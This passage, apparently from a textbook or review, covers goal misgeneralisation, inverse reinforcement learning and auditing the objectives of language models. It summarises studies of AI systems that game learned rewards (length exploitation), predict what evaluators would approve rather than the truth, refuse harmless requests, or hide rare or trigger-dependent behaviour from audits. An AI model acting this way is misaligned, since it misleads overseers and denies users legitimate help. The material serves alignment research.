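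Estimating regret requires an estimate of the best possible return. The practical version of the method uses the highest return the agent has achieved on each level. The idealised version solves each maze with a graph algorithm, which wouldn't be possible for most real tasks.

With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact maximum returns was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. With the practical estimate of those returns, it did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. Chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance. The method therefore underestimated the maximum return, and hence the regret, in those levels.

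Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that current methods don't always find minimax regret policies. When training contained no distinguishing levels, success depended on whether ACCEL's edits could create some. Their proof shows only that misgeneralisation is possible under ordinary training, but it did occur in the experiments when a fairly high share of levels were distinguishing.

Minimax regret ties a policy more closely to R-hat, whether or not R-hat is right. For a recovered reward, the most demanding assumption is therefore that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, which ordinary demonstrations tend to lack. If the demonstrations only include mazes with cheese in the corner, an algorithm may recover a reward for reaching the corner. The adversary would then choose mazes in which going to the cheese earns less of that reward, and training would produce a mouse that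 reliably ignores cheese.

### When no training situation separates the goals

Sometimes an engineer has no training situations that distinguish between two goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about this case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They say the goals diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every optimal policy for the second goal is very bad for the first.

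Friedl and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold and a training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, it may output one that misgeneralises. An agent that pursues the second goal optimally under all distributions also behaves optimally for the first goal in training, so the method may output it. In the other distribution, this agent competently does the wrong thing.

Skalse and Abate found the same ambiguity in demonstrations by an optimal person, and Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning themselves. The ambiguity can arise twice in one project, first when limited demonstrations leave open which reward the person has, and again when limited training leaves open which goal the policy acquires. Identifying the person's reward therefore doesn't settle which goal the policy will acquire.

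Friedl and colleagues apply their result to human feedback. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label in training is right. An AI system trained on those labels may learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. A method that treats agents equally whenever they do equally well in training cannot guarantee the honest agent, which predicts whether code is correct.

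The source of the failure is less clear here than in CoinRun. If the reward is the engineer's judgement, wrong answers about subtle faults would score well, so the reward is at fault by the earlier test of how it scores the bad behaviour. A system that answered honestly would be generalising better than its training objective specifies.

Real training methods are more likely to produce some of the agents that do well in training than others. The result therefore shows that misgeneralisation is possible, but how likely it is depends on which goals a method tends to produce.

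### Which goals training tends to produce

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied those tendencies by training many agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most were then trained to reach a different object. The main analysis covered 108 agents. The researchers tested each one in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and counted how often it reached each object first over 100 attempts.

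The agent chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar objects, although training didn't require it to. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in Boltzmann rationality, and the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, but in Maze II the agent had favoured colour, so an engineer can't rely on a simple rule to predict which feature a network will pick up.

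Values from the first stage also persisted through the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature gained less value than it would have without the overlap. Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients, in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the goal is attractive enough.

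A simplified version shows how an old goal can survive. Suppose that training stops when the goal's value reaches 2, and that colour and shape gain value equally fast.

1. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 1.
2. A red ring then starts with a value of 1, because it is red. It needs only 1 more, which red and ring share equally.
3. Red ends at 1.5, ring at 0.5 and cross at 1.

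The agent now values a red cross at 2.5 and a red ring at 2, so it prefers its old goal to the one it has just learned. It still does well in the second stage, where no crosses appear. In the full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one can change the value of another.

The model uses the same 57 parameters for all the agents, including another 190 trained with or without distracting objects, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. Fitted only to one-stage agents, the model predicted the choices of two-stage agents better than the alternatives the researchers tried. But a version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

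Even if the recovered reward R-hat is perfect, a policy fine-tuned on it may keep goals from its earlier training that never conflict with R-hat during fine-tuning. The evidence comes from one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent, so it is too early to expect the same model to predict how larger systems behave.

### Training on a reward or planning with it

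All these failures concern policies that choose actions without evaluating the reward. An engineer can instead keep R-hat and use it to plan in each new situation. Given a correct R-hat and an accurate model of CoinRun, a planner would compare the possible routes through a level and take one that reaches the coin, because only those earn reward, rather than follow a learned tendency to run right.

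A planner chooses actions by their predicted reward. Giving a trained policy access to the reward doesn't have the same effect. The agent with the misleading partner could observe its penalties and kept following the partner anyway.

Planning therefore removes one source of misgeneralisation, but it depends more on R-hat being right in new states. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights. Alice's reward is −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. In her past bookings, she chose non-stop night flights over flights with a stop. The assistant searches for weights that explain these choices and finds +1 for cost, −5 for stops and +2 for flying at night. Her dislike of stops explains every booking, so the assistant can get the signs of the other two weights wrong and still predict all her past choices.

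Now suppose Alice can choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Her reward is −4 for the day flight and −12 for the night flight, while the assistant's reward, R-hat, is 4 and 11. The assistant maximises R-hat, so it books the night flight. Shah and colleagues class this as goal misgeneralisation because they treat the learned weights as the system's goal. In terms of inner and outer misalignment, it is an outer failure, because R-hat is higher for the flight that is worse for Alice.

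A trained policy would not have looked up R-hat's value for the new flights, so R-hat's errors outside training could not have affected its choices, though it might have chosen badly for other reasons. A planner looks up those values and picks the highest, so it tends to choose options that R-hat overrates, such as the flooded lane. In Villin and colleagues' tests, planning with a reward recovered from one environment did worse in unseen environments than copying the demonstrator's actions.

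Planning in large problems still relies partly on learned behaviour, because a planner that can't search to the end of a task usually uses a learned estimate of what will happen after its last step. For example, a planner that searched ten moves ahead and then used the CoinRun critic would head for the end wall whenever the coin was more than ten moves away, even with a perfect R-hat. Errors in the planner's model of the dynamics can also cause it to choose the wrong actions.

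Whether to plan with R-hat or train a policy on it depends on what the engineer has been able to check. If R-hat uses a few features whose weights remain accurate in the new conditions, planning avoids the risk that a trained policy will pursue something else. If R-hat is a neural network fitted to narrow demonstrations, planning exposes the person to all its errors in unfamiliar states, and a policy restricted to familiar states may be safer.

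### What inverse reinforcement learning can contribute

A recovered reward makes several remedies for inner misalignment possible. An adversary can generate a maze that nobody has solved, and R-hat can still score every route through it, whereas a method that copies actions would need a new demonstration. An engineer can also use R-hat to monitor a deployed policy. If a planner finds a route that scores far higher under R-hat than the one the policy took, the policy is either incompetent or pursuing something else.

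Methods for choosing informative demonstrations might also help. Villin and colleagues' algorithm selects environments in which different rewards lead to different behaviour. An engineer could similarly look for training levels in which R-hat and a suspected proxy lead to different behaviour, though this would extend their work, which deals only with learning the reward. Researchers can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to the trained policy to infer what it has learned to pursue.

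But a more accurate R-hat doesn't by itself make a policy pursue it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a wrong reward and a misgeneralising policy can also occur in the same system. The order in which they are fixed then matters, because making a policy follow a wrong reward more closely can do harm.

A single recovered reward cannot show that a situation is unfamiliar, because it returns a number for any input. For cases where all the available training levels are non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Tu Trinh and colleagues (2024), in which an agent tries to detect unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. Keeping several candidate rewards could help the agent decide when to ask, if the candidates disagree about the new situation.

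## Inverse reinforcement learning with language models

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning with language models in two ways. Some learn a reward from good answers and train a model to maximize it. Others treat a trained model as the demonstrator and try to infer the objective it has learned. Text generation has much simpler dynamics than a road network but far more possible states.

### Text as a Markov decision process

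Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a Markov decision process without a reward function. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics append that token to the text, so if the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". The episode ends when the model picks an end token or reaches a length limit. A discount factor γ below 1 favors shorter answers, whereas with γ = 1 a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300. Engineers usually fit a neural network to supply the missing reward.

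With a language model, each token leads to exactly one text, and appending a token works the same way everywhere. This removes the ambiguity that made transfer between environments so difficult. On ice, an action could have several outcomes, and a reward could differ greatly between them while its average looked harmless.

Potential shaping also matters less. If there is no discounting and finished answers have a potential of zero, all the potentials along an answer cancel except the prompt's. Unlimited samples from a writer who follows the maximum-entropy model therefore determine the total reward of every answer, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt is best, but it prevents comparisons across prompts. For example, an answer about cooking that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 2.

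Behaviour also doesn't determine how the total reward is divided among the tokens. Suppose "is blue" earns 0 for its first token and 2 for its second, while "seems blue" earns 0 and 1. Adding a potential of 10 to the text that ends in "seems" changes the rewards for "seems blue" to 10 and −9. The totals are still 2 and 1, so the writer behaves as before. But if an engineer trains a policy on these token rewards with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, "seems blue" has the higher discounted total, 2.8 compared with 1.6 for "is blue".

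The number of states is the harder problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible continuations of 20 tokens, and any dataset covers almost none of them. The recovered reward therefore depends on how a neural network generalizes to unseen text, and it can still rely on spurious features such as length. The dynamics are also known only while the model is writing. When a user replies or a tool the model called returns a result, the next state is uncertain again and the earlier problems return.

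### Fine-tuning and preference training as reward inference

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict the tokens of good answers. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is behavioural cloning, and that it differs from adversarial methods such as AIRL in the direction of the KL divergence it minimises:

fine-tuning: KL(demonstrators ‖ model)

adversarial imitation: KL(model ‖ demonstrators)

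Suppose half the demonstrators answer in one sentence and half in a full page, and the model is too simple to do both. Fine-tuning heavily penalises the model for giving any demonstrated answer a very low probability, so the model covers every length in between, including half-page answers nobody wrote. Adversarial imitation penalises answers the demonstrators wouldn't write, so the model tends to settle on one of the two lengths.

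Fine-tuning on human-written answers and adversarial imitation can both be read as reward inference. Under the maximum-entropy model, an answer's log-probability is proportional to its reward, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt. A fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward, which is higher for answers that people write more often. Adversarial imitation makes the reward explicit by using the discriminator's log-odds, as AIRL does.

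Preference training also has an implicit reward. When reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where π_ref is the original model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor for prompt x. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy itself until it explains the recorded preferences. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the implied reward gap is ln 4, as in the earlier 80% example.

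A separate reward model is still useful. While the language model is in use, the reward model can score several candidate answers and discard the bad ones, which Sun and van der Schaar regard as a unique advantage. It can also score answers that the language model writes during training, whereas fine-tuning uses only the demonstrators' answers.

### PARED step by step

A discriminator can succeed for the wrong reason. If it has to separate one author's demonstrations from a model's answers, it can learn to recognise the author's punctuation or favourite phrases, and the reward then pays for style. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduce this risk by limiting what the discriminator can see. Their method, PARED, works as follows:

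1. Collect demonstrations. The main experiments used 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, half written for adults and half for children.
2. Sample the model's own answers to the same prompts.
3. Reduce every answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, five numbers for the mix of topics, and the length.
4. For each audience, fit a logistic discriminator D to these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. This takes only 44 weights and a constant, which an engineer can inspect.
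5. Use log D as the reward, either to pick the best of several answers or to train the model with a KL penalty.
6. During training, keep refitting D to the model's recent answers.

The discriminator can do no better than chance exactly when the model's answers and the demonstrations have the same average for each of the 44 quantities. Abbeel and Ng's method matched only the averages of the features. Because the 44 quantities also include squares and products of the features, a model can't, for example, match a mixture of short and long answers by making every answer medium-length.

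For reranking, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and compared the top-scoring answer with another chosen at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded ties. The top-scoring answer won 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children. These gains are modest given that the discriminator ranked a GPT-5.1 answer above a GPT-OSS-20B answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Telling two models apart is a different task from telling one model's good answers from its bad ones, and the 16 candidates were often similar.

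The training experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model. The table shows how often each trained version beat the original.

| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Training on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

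PARED clearly improved the fine-tuned model, but its lead over DPO is small, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED reached about 65% from either starting point, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone.

The third row compares the inferred reward with two of its components. The inferred reward was no better when training started from the original model. After fine-tuning, it was much better for Qwen, but for Google's Gemma 3-4B the plain scores won 75.9% of comparisons and PARED won 61.8%. So the demonstrations sometimes add useful information about how to weigh the features, but sometimes an engineer would do better without them. The improvement after fine-tuning doesn't seem to come from closer imitation, since the model's features moved further from the demonstrations' in those runs.

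### A reward that needs constant refitting

Wiliński and colleagues also tried freezing the discriminator during training. It had learned to rate longer answers as more likely to be demonstrations, so the fine-tuned model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's answers above the demonstrations in about 92% of pairings, but the model's win rate was only 58.1%, well below fine-tuning alone. Refitting the discriminator kept answers near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for the frozen discriminator and 84.6% for the refitted one.

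Because the weights have names, the engineers could see the shortcut directly, which is an advantage over a neural reward model. But the need for refitting shows that PARED doesn't recover a reward that transfers. If training succeeded perfectly, D would be 1/2 for every answer, and log D would reward them all equally. AIRL avoids this by including the policy's probabilities in the discriminator, so that a reward remains when the policy matches the demonstrator. PARED's reward mainly describes how the current model still differs from the demonstrations. Training on it can improve that model, but a new model might exploit it.

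The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and, in a second dataset, from DeepSeek-V3.2, although the paper's title mentions imitating humans. The experiments therefore don't test how well the method handles human mistakes. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that using a single language model as judge may reward that model's preferred style.

### Rewards for reasoning from expert solutions

For mathematics and programming, engineers can often train a model on a reward that checks the final answer. In other fields they may have expert solutions but no such check. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt AIRL to this case. They deal with the authorship problem by putting text from both sources in both classes:

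- The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer.
- The negative examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted.

A critic learns to estimate the probability that each token belongs to a positive example, and the log-odds of that probability become the reward. The researchers compared three versions, training the critic on every token, every 15th token, or only the last token.

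The experiments covered school mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of academic questions, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best of the method's three versions beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of questions correctly when the critic judged only the last token, 78.8% when it judged every 15th token and 38.4% when it judged every token, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. Choosing the best version for each combination somewhat favors the method, but the last-token version was the best in seven of the nine.

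Fanconi and colleagues regard rewards for every token as harder to optimise. We should also expect this difficulty if the demonstrations contain little information about how the total reward divides among the tokens. They report that these detailed rewards can also locate the first error in a solution with up to 86.1% accuracy. Using the reward to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points.

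The method needs no answer checker, but comparing a solution's final answer with the expert's is very close to having one. The method is therefore hardest to apply to tasks like essay writing, where a learned reward would be most valuable, because two good essays don't share a final answer. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) avoid the need for matching answers by training a critic to reason about which answer is the expert's and which is the model's. That brings back the risk that the critic recognises the author. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2026) combine a discriminator with an answer checker, so that the demonstrations affect only how the model presents a correct solution. Wiliński and colleagues report that this discriminator, too, exploited length when it was given whole stories, and that training was more stable when it was given summaries.

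### Treating a trained model as the demonstrator

The second use is to infer what an already trained model is optimising. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Jared Joselowitz and colleagues applied a maximum-margin algorithm, like Ng and Russell's, to models trained with human feedback, and then trained new models on the rewards they recovered. Later researchers objected that the method returns a single reward although many fit the model's behaviour.

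If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β turned a baseline model π₀ into π_E, and training found the best policy, then the formula behind DPO gives the reward as β log(π_E / π₀), plus a constant for each prompt. An auditor who can read both models' probabilities can calculate this for any answer, while one who can only collect answers has to estimate it. Either way, the auditor would like something easier to understand than a ratio of probabilities from two enormous networks.

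In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the reward from answers alone. They show a reward network one answer from the trained model and several from the baseline, all to the same prompt, and train it to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability that each answer came from the trained model is proportional to π_E / π₀, and the constant for the prompt cancels because all the answers share it. For example, suppose the network must choose between answers A and B. If the trained model is four times as likely as the baseline to write A, and equally likely to write B, the network should pick A 80% of the time. They then use a sparse autoencoder to break the reward into features that people can interpret.

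Beigi and colleagues tested this on models with three known faults: exploiting an artificial reward model, writing at excessive length, and refusing harmless requests. The recovered rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and models trained on them won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original models. The method also found features responsible for the faults, but it needed a small set of examples of each fault, so it is better suited to explaining known faults than to discovering new ones.

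The formula yields a reward for almost any pair of models, however someone produced the second. If we fine-tuned a model on a novelist's letters, we could call the logarithm of the resulting probability ratio a reward. Similarly, we could say that a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of keeping water in the bottle, although it isn't pursuing that objective. Finding a reward that explains the difference between two models doesn't show that either of them is pursuing anything.

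### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, address the objection that many rewards fit by applying Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their main demonstrators were language models that they had trained to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The audit has three stages:

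1. Estimate a distribution over rewards. For each prompt, the auditor takes one continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from the baseline, and treats the trained model's as preferred. The reward is a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal states. The auditor starts with a normal prior for the weights and updates it with the Bradley-Terry model over five rounds of data.
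2. Check where the distribution is uncertain. The auditor separates uncertainty about the weights from uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known.
3. Retrain the baseline on the mean reward, and compare the result with a model trained on the true reward.

The recovered reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75.2% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, where the true reward was a model of helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Toxicity may not explain all of the accuracy on the first task. On a set of high-risk prompts, the baseline models wrote toxic text only 12% to 26% of the time. If the rates were similar in the pairs, a reward that identified every toxic continuation and chose at random otherwise would be right at most 63% of the time. The rest of the accuracy would have to come from finer differences, which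 could be milder language or just the trained model's style.

The distribution over weights was much narrower after the five rounds than after one, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that the ambiguity had shrunk. But the accuracy on pairs was 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five. A Bayesian posterior narrows as data accumulate even when its assumptions are wrong, as with the household robot that became increasingly certain about strawberry yoghurt.

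The uncertainty check gave better results. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected answers. A toxicity classifier had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the variance of the reward had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data. Part of this correlation follows from the mathematics, because the variance of a weighted sum of features is itself a kind of squared distance. A high variance is therefore a good sign that a text is unusual, but the reward can still be wrong when the variance is low.

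In the retraining stage, models trained on the reward from the second round or later became about as non-toxic as models trained on the true reward. Models trained on the first-round reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words only because they are so short. Training on the reward exposed a fault that its accuracy on pairs did not, as Tien and colleagues also found with robots.

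### Learning from the pairs that a reward gets wrong

Most pairs in such a dataset are easy, so a reward can fit them without being precise. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, concentrates on "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. One part of the reward learns from all the pairs, and the other learns only from the failures, under a stricter requirement that the preferred text score well above the other. Training begins with clear errors and moves on to subtler ones.

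Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit, but the smaller set can exclude the true reward. A continuation counts as preferred only because the trained model produced it, and sometimes the baseline's continuation will be less toxic. No positive multiple of the true reward can satisfy the constraint from such a pair, and these are exactly the pairs that will count as failures under a nearly correct reward.

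The experiments used 20,000 pairs for each of four models with up to 410 million parameters. The table gives the results for the maximum-entropy versions on Pythia-410M. A higher AUC means better separation of toxic from non-toxic text, and the STARC distance from the true reward ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
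| Failures identified by small margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance, but in their figures it is the furthest from the true reward, even though it is the best classifier. The version that came closer to the true reward than the standard method used toxicity labels, which an auditor who didn't already know the objective would not have.

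The method did help in retraining. Toxicity fell to about 6% with the failure-aware reward and 9% with the standard one, compared with 4% for the true reward. On 10,000 comments written by people, the failure-aware reward was right and the standard one wrong in 1,001 cases, and the reverse happened in 457. This shows that the reward recognises toxicity in a new kind of text. It doesn't show whether the trained model would avoid toxicity in a new kind of conversation, because the model doesn't use the reward when it generates text.

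### Predicting a model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts

Detoxification is a convenient test because the researchers already know the reward. They chose it, trained the demonstrator on it, used prompts likely to provoke toxic text, and checked the result against the same classifier. Their success shows that inverse reinforcement learning can roughly confirm an objective that someone already suspects. An auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know which prompts to use. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a reward recovered from this data is specialised to detoxification and may miss the model's other preferences.

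A reward that reproduces a model's outputs on one set of prompts is weak evidence about how the model behaves on others. The reward network and the language model may generalise differently, so the recovered reward may not match the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts. Retraining can't rule out this mismatch if the test prompts resemble the training prompts, since two agents can behave identically in training and pursue different goals elsewhere, as in CoinRun.

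Rare behaviour and behaviour that training changed by accident are especially likely to escape notice. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 20,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no example. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. A reward inferred only from the narrow task would not reveal this.

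Language models have an advantage over people as demonstrators. Shah's idealised experiments place a person in any simulated situation. Doing this with a language model is close to ordinary practice, and each trial costs very little. An auditor could search for prompts where the plausible rewards predict different answers, much as Villin and colleagues choose environments, and sample the model's answers to them. The auditor could then reject or refit any reward whose predictions were wrong. Used this way, a recovered reward would be a useful source of predictions to check, although the search would still miss any behaviour that depends on something none of the candidate rewards represents, such as a particular trigger phrase.
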